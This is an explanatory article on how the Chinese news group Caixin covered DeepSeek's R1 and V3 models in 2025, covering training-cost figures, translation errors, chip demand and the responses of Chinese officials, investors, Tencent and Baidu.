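# Caixin's coverage of DeepSeek R1 and China's open-weight AI models in 2025

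## Caixin, DeepSeek and the release of R1

Caixin is a Beijing news group best known for its Chinese-language business weekly and its investigative reporting. In January 2025 it reported on DeepSeek, a little-known AI company in Hangzhou that had just released R1, a language model that works through problems in written steps before answering. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and said it had trained the underlying model on about two thousand chips for less than $6 million. A week after the release, Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value. Caixin kept covering the story during the year as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models, released rival ones and competed for the new users.

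### The publisher and its readers

Hu Shuli founded Caixin in 2009 after leaving the financial magazine *Caijing*, along with much of its newsroom, in a dispute partly about coverage of sensitive current affairs. Caixin's first large investor was the Zhejiang Daily Press Group, a state-owned newspaper conglomerate. According to Shine's *Tencent acquires stake in Caixin*, the group paid 40 million yuan for 40% of the company, and the internet company Tencent later bought a stake of undisclosed size. China Media Capital, a government-backed investment fund, took over the 40% at the end of 2013, according to people close to the deal cited in the South China Morning Post's *New boss, and backing, for Hu Shuli's Caixin Media group*. Associated Press' *China boots Caixin financial news from approved media list* (2021) is therefore only partly accurate in calling Caixin "privately funded".

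Caixin says that a committee of outside academics and intellectuals, chaired by the economist Wu Jinglian, safeguards it against its owners. The committee can appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief. Caixin's reporting is probably better evidence of its independence. Bloomberg's *China Removes Caixin From List of Official News Outlets* credits the group with stories on official corruption, pollution and public anger at the government. In 2016, Caixin published an article revealing that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had removed one of Caixin's articles.

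The same regulator cut Caixin's reach five years later. Chinese news portals such as Sina have no licence to gather news on current affairs and may only repost it from sources on an official list. On 20 October 2021 the regulator issued a new list of 1,356 sources that left out Caixin, which had been on the 2016 list. DW reported the removal alongside a government plan, published twelve days earlier, to bar private capital from news organisations. The effect on Caixin is less clear. David Bandurski pointed out in China Media Project's *China Updates Rules on Reposting News* (2021) that Caixin already kept much of its work behind a paywall and forbade reposting without permission, and that the list has little to do with what its reporters may investigate. His reading seems the sounder one, and it implies that the measure kept Caixin's journalism from a mass audience without restricting its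 reporting. Caixin is still subject to the general controls on Chinese media, as the 2016 takedown showed.

Caixin reported more than 1.2 million paying subscribers by May 2024. Its marketing page, *Group Subscriptions*, lists commercial banks, asset managers, Fortune 500 companies and the governments of G20 countries among its institutional readers. This description is promotional and may be exaggerated, but it fits the DeepSeek coverage, which focuses much more on capital spending, company valuations and the monthly rent of servers than on how the models work.

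### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, a graduate of Zhejiang University, founded in 2015 to trade Chinese securities by algorithm. The fund managed nearly $14 billion by 2021. Liu, Qu and Jia (2025) report in *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI* that High-Flyer had been buying Nvidia chips since 2019, well before the release of ChatGPT led other Chinese companies to seek them. According to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, Liang brought a stock of 10,000 chips into AI research. In 2023 High-Flyer made its AI team a separate company, DeepSeek, which sought no outside investors. Its first models drew little notice, but it priced V2, released in May 2024, so low that ByteDance and Alibaba cut their own prices.

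V3, a general-purpose language model, followed on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that make up the model. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to TechNode's *DeepSeek launches new AI model with 671 billion parameters, rivaling GPT-4o* (2024). Only 37 billion of the parameters are used for any given token, a design called mixture of experts. Many layers of the network contain a set of parallel blocks, the experts, and a small router scores them for each token and sends the token only to those that score best. V3 has 256 experts and uses eight of them at a time, as Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* when the files appeared online. Liu and colleagues describe the method as routing tasks to "specialized smaller models", which is a little misleading because the experts are parts of one network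 and the router chooses again for every token. The design reduces computation but not memory, since a computer that serves the model must still hold all the parameters, and the files total 688 gigabytes.

DeepSeek made R1, released on 20 January 2025, by further training the base version of V3, which had learned only to continue text. In the reinforcement learning it used, the model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, for instance in mathematics or coding. Training then makes attempts that score above the average of their batch more likely, and those below it less likely. The first product of this method, R1-Zero, developed problem-solving strategies without being shown how to reason, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, but it also tended to mix languages and produce unreadable text. For R1,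 DeepSeek therefore combined two stages of reinforcement learning with two stages of fine-tuning on examples, as the Japanese technical site gihyo.jp explained in *DeepSeek推論型のLLM「DeepSeek-R1」リリース* (2025). The examples gave the model a starting pattern for its reasoning and for ordinary tasks such as writing, and part of the reinforcement learning trained it to give answers that people prefer.

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had launched four months earlier, on five of eleven benchmarks. This near-tie would not have caused such a stir if R1 had been closed like o1. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, or weights, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* lists military applications and the generation of false information among the uses that V3's narrower licence had ruled out. "Open-weight"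 is a more exact term for these models than "open-source", which Caixin and most of the press use, because DeepSeek did not release their training data.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama. News about R1 in the following weeks could refer to these models, which are far weaker than the full one. When Tencent's cloud business announced R1 on 2 February, for example, it offered four of the distilled models.

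In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, along with equipment for making semiconductors. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of China's open-weight models with this shock. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with links between chips slow enough to stay within the limits. *China's DeepSeek Proves Limited Resources Are No Barrier to Catching Up* (Liu and Cheng, 2025) recounts that Washington restricted the H800 as well a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A large model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the slower links were a handicap, and much of DeepSeek's engineering went into working around it.

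### The coverage in order

Liu and Cheng's article was an early piece of analysis for Caixin's English readers. Caixin put it online on 27 January 2025 at 7:16 p.m. Beijing time (6:16 a.m. in New York), a little over three hours before American markets opened. By the close, Nvidia had fallen nearly 17% and lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss by any listed company up to then. TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and other chip companies fell too. In *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues put the losses across technology stocks at nearly $1 trillion. Investors reasoned that if a company could build a leading model with so few chips, demand for expensive ones might slow.

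Liu and Cheng asked how DeepSeek had succeeded. The Chinese executives and founders they interviewed credited its good engineers and the advantage of following a path that OpenAI had already shown to work. The article does not discuss share prices, and it is useful today partly because it records what people in the Chinese industry thought before the crash shifted attention to Wall Street.

Caixin was slower than TechNode, a trade publication that had covered V3 on 27 December, a full month earlier. Searches turn up no earlier article about V3 or R1 on Caixin's Chinese site, but search engines index very little of caixin.com, so one may exist. A late start would not have been unusual. Interconnect's *DeepSeek's Three Idiosyncratic Advantages* says people in China discussed V3 much less at its release than people abroad did. Caixin had already interviewed people in the industry, and Liu and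 Cheng draw on its interviews with Jiang Daxin, founder of the startup StepFun, and Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI.

Caixin's coverage changed subject after the crash. *Answering the Nine Crucial Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), a commentary published on 7 February, discussed whether DeepSeek would need more computing power as its use grew and whether its success would bring tighter US export restrictions. The first cover story, by Liu, Qu and Jia, followed three days later. It retells the crash and DeepSeek's history, but its longest argument is about whether American technology companies were spending too much on data centres.

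The second cover story, on 3 March, focused on China. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI*, describe Tencent, Baidu and others hurrying to build R1 into their products while DeepSeek's own app repeatedly showed users messages that its servers were busy. Tencent features prominently in the article, but the English text doesn't mention the stake it had bought in Caixin. Tencent may have sold the stake by then, so the omission is only a reason for some caution.

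Caixin's cover story of 29 December, *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025), described a market in which internet giants were fighting over users, hardware, talent and capital. On 1 January 2026 Caixin published a review of the year, *DeepSeek's Breakout Rewrites U.S.-China AI Race*.

### Three versions of one article

Most people outside China read Caixin in English, but its cover stories are originally Chinese articles in *Caixin Weekly*. Editors at Caixin Global, the group's English arm, then produce an English version, often condensed and with an added author. Caixin also publishes a machine translation of the Chinese article, with a machine-written summary underneath. The February cover story exists in all these forms, and Caixin published the machine translation twice, as *What DeepSeek Achieved* (Liu and Qu, 2025) on 8 February and as *The Sudden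 Rise of DeepSeek Shakes the Fundamental Logic of AI Investment* (Liu and Qu, 2025) two days later.

Caixin's Chinese and English titles differ in emphasis. The Chinese title of the February cover story is about the logic of investing in AI, while the title of the edited English version is about the future of AI. In March, the Chinese editors asked who could make use of DeepSeek's traffic, a question kept in the machine translation, *Who Can Harness DeepSeek's Massive Traffic* (Liu, Qu and Guan, 2025). The English editors chose a title about a race for Chinese dominance. Caixin's English headlines therefore make it seem more concerned with national rivalry than its Chinese headlines do.

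The machine-made texts have worse errors in their numbers. The summary attached to the 10 February translation gives the cost of training V3 as "$557.6 million". The correct figure, which appears in the 8 February summary, is $5.576 million, a hundred times less. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Chinese magazine, prints the sum as 557.6万美元, which suggests the cause. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands (万) and hundred millions (亿), and the software seems to have translated 万 as "million". Translating 亿 as "billion" makes figures ten times too large, and the summary of the March cover has several errors that fit. It says that Together AI, an American startup, raised $3.05 billion instead of $305 million, and that Zhipu AI is worth 200 billion yuan instead of something over 20 billion. The February summary gives High-Flyer's assets in 2021 as "nearly a trillion yuan". They were about 100 billion,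 which agrees with the $14 billion in the edited English.

Names are also mistranslated. High-Flyer's Chinese name, 幻方, means "magic square", but its first character alone suggests illusion, so the fund appears as "MirageFund" in one summary and "Phantom Quant" in another. Elsewhere it appears as "Quantum Hedge Fund", which confuses "quantitative" with "quantum". Human editors make that mistake too, as when Jiang and colleagues refer to Liang's "quantum trading operation" in the *South China Morning Post*.

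Caixin labels the summaries "AI generated, for reference only" and warns that the translations may contain inaccuracies. These warnings are hard to reconcile with its undated *Editorial Policy* page, where Caixin promises that people review and verify all AI-generated text before publication. The policy may be newer than the articles.

The edited English is much safer to rely on. Full texts of the January analysis and both early cover stories are available on Global Neighbours, a website that reprints them with Caixin's permission. The edited English also contains errors. Liu and Cheng's article reports benchmark tests comparing R1 with Llama 4, which Meta had not yet released. The February cover story calls High-Flyer a "private equity firm", probably because the Chinese term 私募 includes both private equity and hedge funds.

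The error most likely to mislead readers is in the March cover story, which introduces R1 as an "inference model". Chinese uses the same word, 推理, for reasoning, which distinguishes R1 from V3, and for inference, the computing work of running a finished model for users. The two February machine translations render the same Chinese sentence differently, one calling OpenAI's o1 an inference model and the other a reasoning model. The March error is more confusing because Liu and colleagues also write at length about rising demand for actual inference, meaning the chips and servers needed to answer users' questions.

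## How cheap the models were, and whether China still needed more chips

### Following and engineering

Liu and Cheng report two explanations for DeepSeek's success from people in the Chinese industry, but do not clearly separate them. One is that a follower spends less than a pioneer. An entrepreneur who makes software for training and running AI models told Caixin that followers can copy 90% of a result for 1% of the cost, and that the strategy works in the long term. He thought it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to build a million-chip cluster, but expected following to keep them from lagging too far behind.

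Jiang Daxin of StepFun said that OpenAI keeps its methods secret, but each release proves that an approach works, so a company that cannot afford to explore several routes can wait and take the one that succeeded. StepFun planned to catch up within six months, then secure its position, and only then innovate by building its models into applications.

The other explanation was engineering. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI had predicted in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that the US would make the breakthroughs and China would have the better engineers, and he wrote after DeepSeek's releases that he felt vindicated. He told Caixin that 01.AI had less than a tenth of OpenAI's funding, and that its training costs were 3% of OpenAI's and its inference costs a fortieth. These figures are hard to use because they come from a founder describing his own company, and the article does not say which models he was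 comparing or whether they were equally good.

R1 fits the first explanation fairly well. OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, and DeepSeek roughly matched it four months later, less than Jiang's six. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) attributed the speed to the method being so new that it still offered large gains for little computation. They expected the lag to grow once the leading companies scaled it up. V3 owes more to engineering. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, notes that DeepSeek had developed most of what went into it during 2024. Epoch AI still guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency.

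### What $5.576 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training V3 cost $5.576 million, the figure that became famous, by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H800. Divided among 2,048 chips, the work took 1,361 hours per chip, or about 57 days. Pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text, took 2.664 million of the GPU hours, extending the length of text that V3 can handle took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The rent is notional, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues.

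Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the training hours, so Epoch AI checked them against the model's design. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's cluster could have completed these in the reported time at about 23% of its theoretical speed, a mediocre rate. Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had needed so many hours, and blamed the traffic between chips that a mixture of experts creates. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to the same model and predicted about 2.5 million hours, a tenth below DeepSeek's number. Its dollar estimate, $2.9 million, is much lower than DeepSeek's only because it assumes a lower hourly price.

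Both checks rely on DeepSeek's claim that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, because the training data is not public. But anyone can count the parameters in the published files, and that amount of text is normal for a model of this size, so the figure is very probably right for what it covers.

Caixin compared it with Meta's Llama, but its articles give different totals. The February cover story by Liu and colleagues says that Llama-3.1-405B took over 30 million GPU hours. A Caixin commentary from three days earlier, by Huang Leping and Chen Xudong of the brokerage Huatai Securities, gives 39.3 million for "Llama 3". The totals differ because the analysts added up all three sizes of Llama 3.1, which took 30.84 million, 7.0 million and 1.46 million hours according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page.

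The cover story's number is the right one for comparing V3 with a single model. By that number, V3 took one-eleventh of the hours that Llama-3.1-405B did, the same ratio that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in a post that Willison quoted. The larger total would make it one-fourteenth. Most of the gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama-3.1-405B uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses.

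At $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million, so DeepSeek spent 9% as much on a model that did better on most tests. That is a large saving, but 9% is still far more than the entrepreneur's 1%. He may have meant 1% of the pioneer's total spending, including failed experiments, in which case nobody outside the pioneering companies can check his figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 only that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to a Reuters report published by CTV News.

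Liu and Cheng also reported a warning from a technical executive at a leading Chinese model company. He told them that DeepSeek's figure of $5.58 million covered a single training run, and that preliminary experiments and data preparation could easily double it. This is consistent with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which excludes earlier research and ablation experiments from the figure. Ablation experiments remove or change one component to see what it contributes. The figure also omits the cost of making the R1-series model whose outputs were used in V3's final tuning. A few paragraphs before the executive's warning, Liu and Cheng themselves confuse the cost of the final run with the cost of the model when they ask why rivals need hundreds of millions of dollars if DeepSeek could produce V3 for a few million.

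Huang and Chen reported much larger sums in Caixin. Citing SemiAnalysis, they wrote that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs and that its total cost of ownership could reach $2.57 billion over the next four years. In the SemiAnalysis report, Patel and colleagues estimate about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating them, which together come close to $2.57 billion. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the stronger H100s, and that it had ordered more H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China.

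This is an outside estimate, and whether DeepSeek had the H100s is disputed. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of them after the export ban, while Nvidia said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News. DeepSeek also shares its chips with High-Flyer, which uses some of them for trading. If the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, together they could have trained V3 in less than two and a half days. The $2.57 billion also covers everything else the chips do over several years, including research and answering users, so it is not a corrected price for V3. Patel and colleagues call the "$6M" headline wrong and compare it to presenting one line of a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. Their criticism of the headlines is fair, but DeepSeek had stated what its figure left out.

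### The bill for R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1's additional training. Patel and colleagues thought it left the number out deliberately, because the number would show that the company had more chips than people supposed. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 in the supplement to a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks down the $294,000 cost, again at $2 per GPU hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, creating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. Reuters' account, carried by CTV News, gives the $294,000, the 512 H800 chips and the 80 hours of training without this breakdown, so a reader would naturally but wrongly assume that the 80 hours account for the full cost. Running 512 chips for 80 hours uses about 41,000 GPU hours, which cost $82,000. Most of the remainder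 went to R1-Zero, which used the same 512 chips for 198 hours.

The $294,000 does not include the base model, V3, which cost about $6 million more, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly notes. Using the unrounded V3 figure, the total for both is about $5.9 million. The $294,000 also leaves out wages and DeepSeek's tests of its method on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. Those tests used older A100 chips, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not report how many hours they took.

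Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, more than three times the disclosed cost. It had to guess how many sample answers the model wrote at each step of reinforcement learning, and it used a number from DeepSeek's earlier work that was over a hundred times too high. The cost estimate was still fairly close, which suggests that DeepSeek's chips ran much less efficiently in this stage than in pre-training. The disclosure also weakens the suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding a huge run, because the 512 chips it used were only a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. It is unclear whether Caixin covered the disclosure.

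### Prices and costs

Liu and Cheng report that, by Caixin's calculations, R1's "inference cost" was one-25th to one-50th of OpenAI's "pricing". The comparison does not cover training costs. The range probably comes from the companies' published rates, which DeepSeek (2025) listed when it released R1 and OpenAI lists on its *o1* page. Both companies charge developers per million tokens, with separate rates for the text a user sends and the text the model writes, and a discount for recently processed input kept in a cache.

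| Price per million tokens | R1 | o1 | o1 price divided by R1 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.14 | $7.50 | 54 |
| Other input | $0.55 | $15.00 | 27 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 | 27 |

*DeepSeek“吸睛”破局背后* (2025), a Chinese newspaper article from the time, lists prices in yuan that give the same ratios. The figure of one-fiftieth thus holds only for cached input. Output usually makes up most of the bill, because a reasoning model generates a lot of text before it answers, and the ratio for output is one to 27. In their Huatai commentary, however, Huang and Chen gave only the more dramatic end of the range. They wrote in Caixin that DeepSeek had cut its inference costs to one-fiftieth of OpenAI's, and did not mention prices.

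Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's large markups probably explained most of the price difference and that DeepSeek was charging little more than its costs. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win market share. They noted that Google already offered a comparable reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, for less than R1. Neither group had seen either company's accounts, but if they are even roughly right, R1 was much less than 27 times cheaper to run.

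DeepSeek did make inference cheaper. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for all the preceding text, which take up so much memory that they limit how many users a chip can serve. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses these results before storing them. Patel and colleagues estimate that this cuts memory use per query by about 93% compared with the standard method.

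Running the model was still expensive for anyone with many users. Yuan Jinhui, whose Beijing startup SiliconFlow runs open-weight models for customers, told Liu and colleagues that V3 needed at least 80 servers with H100 chips, at a monthly rent of 5 million to 6 million yuan. Seven or eight months of that rent would equal V3's reported training cost. The March cover story by Liu and colleagues describes a much cheaper option, a machine with eight of Nvidia's consumer GPUs that runs "a full DeepSeek-R1 model" for about 100,000 yuan. This claim is doubtful because Nvidia's largest consumer card at the time had 32 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold 256 gigabytes, while V3's files take up 688. Such a machine would have to compress the model heavily or keep most of it in slower memory.

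### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

DeepSeek's low training costs led Liu and colleagues to ask in February whether American investment in AI was bloated. US technology companies were spending about $200 billion a year on AI, nearly half of it on Nvidia's chips, and DeepSeek seemed to need far fewer. The sceptics in the article were worried about revenue, and had mostly made their case before R1. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated in 2023 that buyers of Nvidia's chips would need $200 billion in lifetime revenue to recover their investment, a figure he had raised to $600 billion by mid-2024. Daron Acemoglu, an economist and Nobel laureate, expected generative AI to raise American productivity by only 0.5% in ten years. A cheap rival added to these doubts by making it harder to see how the spending would pay off.

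The companies' chief executives answered that demand would move to inference. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that serving AI to huge numbers of people would take vast computing power even if training became more efficient, and the heads of Alphabet and Microsoft made similar arguments. They had an interest in reassuring shareholders, but their spending plans were consistent with what they said. The article reports that Google had signalled more measured investment, but also, a few lines later, that it planned to raise capital spending from $52.5 billion to $75 billion. Meta planned to raise its capital spending from $39.2 billion to between $60 billion and $65 billion.

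In Caixin, Huang and Chen distinguished exploratory computing, which companies need to develop frontier models, from applied computing, which serves users. Exploration had driven the surge in chip sales, and they expected exploration to continue as long as it brought results. They thought DeepSeek's need for more chips would grow with its popularity but was "not substantial at the current stage". This was a poor judgement, because DeepSeek's app was already turning users away.

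By March, Liu and colleagues were reporting soaring demand for computing power in China. Tencent had more than 200,000 GPUs, not all of them in service, but it ran short after adding R1 to its WeChat app and had to ration computing among its applications, its own Hunyuan models and its cloud customers. Sources told Caixin that ByteDance had recently bought 100,000 modified Nvidia chips, which the company denied. On 24 February Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. R1 also led some companies to wonder what its training methods could achieve with tens of thousands of chips, if a small cluster could produce such a model.

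The two cover stories are compatible because they describe different quantities. DeepSeek reduced the computing needed to train a model of a given quality and to produce each token. The total computing needed for inference also depends on how many questions people ask and how many tokens each answer takes. R1 was free to use and attracted an enormous number of users, and it writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it. Patel and colleagues thought the idea was overhyped but closer to the truth than talk of a glut. Four days after the crash, they wrote that the new models had already affected prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

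The research firm IDC forecast that inference requests in China would rise from between 20 billion and 30 billion a day in 2024 to as many as 800 billion in 2025, according to Liu and colleagues. That would be 27 to 40 times as many, which would outweigh any plausible saving per request. This was only a forecast, and IDC's China vice-president was describing a boom in AI hardware sales at the same time.

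Demand, export controls and stockpiling all contributed to the Chinese shortage. Export controls limited what companies could buy. An Alibaba insider told Caixin that firms which had stockpiled tens of thousands of GPUs, but could not build large models, were waiting for buyers while the big companies waited for lower prices. The fast-follower strategy can save a company from paying for failed research, but it does little to ease the shortage because every follower still needs chips to serve its own users.

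The big American technology companies raised their spending plans during 2025 and planned to spend even more in 2026. Alibaba planned to spend roughly $17 billion a year, less than a third of what Meta alone had intended to spend in 2025.

Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected demand for its chips to slow were wrong, at least for the next two years. It is harder to tell whether the spending was bloated, because a company can use every chip it buys and still lose money on them.

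## How Chinese officials, investors and rival labs responded

### Two symposiums

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang sought opinions on government policy. State television showed him among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state conglomerates, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile republished by Fidelity. R1 can hardly have been the reason for his invitation, because almost nobody outside the company had used it yet. Officials had probably noticed DeepSeek through V3 or the 2024 price war.

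Four weeks later, on 17 February, Liang and other private entrepreneurs attended a symposium with President Xi Jinping. *Two Giants Compete for Position in AI* (Liu and Guan, 2025) reports that Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, sat next to Liang and that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, also attended. The edited English version, Caixin's *Alibaba Fights Tencent for Dominance Over AI in China* (2025), says Liang sat beside both of them.

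Within about a day of the meeting, Caixin published commentaries on it by two brokerage economists. In *Why Xi’s Meeting with Business Leaders is Good News for China’s Economy* (2025), Lu Zhe of Soochow Securities interpreted the timing as a promise of support, since new American tariffs were hurting private companies, which had produced 64.9% of China's exports in 2024. According to the article's machine-made summary, Lu cited DeepSeek and the animated film *Ne Zha 2* as recent private-sector successes. According to the summary of *Six Messages on the Private Sector From Xi’s Meeting With Business Leaders* (2025), Zhang Jun of China Galaxy Securities credited a similar symposium in November 2018 with preparing the way for a three-year bull market. Zhang also noted that the guest list had shifted from high-end manufacturing towards fields such as AI, chips and robotics.

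These commentaries are mainly about policy towards private business, with DeepSeek only as an example. The comparison with 2018 is less reassuring than Zhang made it sound, because two years after that meeting regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, and began a long campaign against internet companies.

The premier's annual work report mentioned large AI models for the first time in March 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

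### Government offices and state companies

Local governments moved faster than the ministries. Liu and colleagues report in their March cover story that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was the first to install the full R1 in a government system, and that more than 20,000 public servants were using it for paperwork and residents' enquiries. Shenzhen Government Online, the city's website, describes the system as supporting over 20,000 civil servants. That figure may be the number with access, which is usually much higher than the number who use a new tool.

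Another Shenzhen district, Futian, introduced 70 AI assistants for 240 government functions, including policy drafting and the review of legal documents. Its officials reported that processing time had fallen by 90% and that the assistants were 95% accurate, but Caixin does not explain how they measured either figure. At 95% accuracy, one result in twenty would be wrong, and the time saved depends on whether anyone checks the results.

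By late February, Hohhot, Guangzhou, Wuxi and Wenzhou had also put DeepSeek into public services. Some agencies asked for the full model but settled for a lesser version when they learned the running cost, which was as much as 200,000 yuan a month for some county systems. Two weeks at that rate would cost about 100,000 yuan, which is another reason to doubt the claim that a machine at that price can run the full R1.

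State companies that had paid for their own models also turned to R1. China National Petroleum Corporation had built a model for the energy industry, but over the Lunar New Year it worked with China Mobile to install R1 on Chinese hardware. Sinopec and Sinochem followed. Cloud companies had struggled to interest customers in open models before the holiday, but afterward customers were pressing them for DeepSeek.

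This evidence shows how quickly Chinese institutions installed R1, but not how much they gained from it. The analysts who spoke to Caixin expected demand to last at least a year and then to depend on whether users could justify the expense. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly found that DeepSeek's success had sped up adoption but raised questions about whether China's national AI strategy was economically viable.

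### Investors

The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, had risen more than 31% since the start of the year when Liu and colleagues published their March cover story. Bank of America called DeepSeek's rise China's "Alibaba moment", and Goldman Sachs forecast that it could attract more than $200 billion of investment. One Hong Kong fund manager told Caixin that investors did not need to understand the technology, because DeepSeek had changed the story they told about Chinese shares. Another said that the prospects of China's technology giants had not fundamentally changed. The managers' explanation is more convincing than the banks' claims, since the companies' profits could not have changed much in two months. DeepSeek also cannot explain the whole rise in the index, because Xi's symposium and Alibaba's 380 billion yuan investment plan came in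 the same weeks.

Venture capitalists also changed their minds. Zhu Xiaohu, a managing partner at GSR Ventures, had previously dismissed foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. He now said that DeepSeek's valuation did not matter to him so long as he could invest, though the company was not selling shares. Analysts thought that if Liang needed money, he would have to choose between state-backed funds and cloud companies.

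The change was unwelcome for the startups known as the Six Tigers. Just before R1, their founders had sounded confident in Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* that Chinese models were closing the gap with American ones. The Chinese version, published on 6 January by Caixin (2025), reported that four of the six, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot AI, were each valued at more than 20 billion yuan. By March, Liu and colleagues were warning that the startups had to keep pace with DeepSeek or face a painful revaluation. Han Yan of Heart Capital thought DeepSeek had reduced the value of proprietary models in the short term, and compared it to Android, the free operating system that weakened makers of closed ones.

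The article doesn't report any funding round at a lower price, so the revaluation was still a prediction. Most of the Tigers went quiet after R1, reorganised and lost employees, according to KrASIA's *China’s “AI tigers” return to the ring*, and Baichuan and 01.AI were missing from Shanghai's big AI conference in July. But those two began retreating before R1, according to the machine-made summary of Caixin's year-end cover story, which dates 01.AI's withdrawal from training foundation models to mid-2024 and the start of Baichuan's to the end of that year.

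Some investors turned to companies that host other people's models. SiliconFlow, which had put R1 on Huawei's chips within days of the holiday, raised more than 100 million yuan on 19 February. Liu and colleagues report that investors considered such infrastructure the safest investment because they expected DeepSeek's rapid adoption to increase demand for computing services. But anyone with enough chips can host the same free weights, and the internet giants have the most chips. In June, Alibaba's cloud business led SiliconFlow's next funding round and connected the startup's service to its own platform, according to the summary of Caixin's cover story that month. The market was also small, with all Chinese sales of models as a cloud service totalling 1.29 billion yuan ($184 million) in the first half of 2025, according to the year-end summary. ByteDance had 37.5% of that market.

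### Tencent and Baidu

Tencent had its own model, Hunyuan, but on 13 February Pony Ma decided to put R1 into the company's chatbot, Yuanbao. Three days later Tencent quietly gave some users of WeChat, its messaging app, a search function that ran on R1. WeChat had 1.38 billion monthly users, and people use it throughout the day, whereas they open a separate chatbot only occasionally. Tencent insiders told Liu and colleagues that even a few minutes of AI search per person overloaded the servers and made requests fail. By 17 February, the day Pony Ma sat beside Liang in Beijing, Tencent was sending users from WeChat to Yuanbao for AI search.

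The retreat helped Yuanbao, whose downloads passed those of DeepSeek's own app within weeks, but it hurt Hunyuan. The two machine-made summaries of the June cover story disagree on whether Tencent paused all of Hunyuan's training or only some of it. A partial pause is more likely, because Tencent released two new Hunyuan models around that time, ten days apart. According to both summaries, AI chat returned to WeChat on 16 April, when Tencent put Yuanbao inside the app. *China Tech Giants Battle to Build the Ultimate AI Concierge* (Guan, Gu and Yang, 2026) reports that WeChat's own AI agent reached selected users in late June 2026, sixteen months after the failed test.

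Baidu also began offering search with R1 on 16 February, alongside its own Ernie model, and drew more than 10 million users in the first hour after adding it to its home page. It made a bigger change when it promised to make Ernie open source from 30 June. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long maintained that only closed models were viable, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shifts Ernie AI Model To Open Source*. Baidu released Ernie 4.5 and a reasoning model, X1, in March and made its chatbot free weeks earlier than planned, according to Fortune (2025). The open version of Ernie 4.5 came in ten variants under a permissive licence, The Decoder reported.

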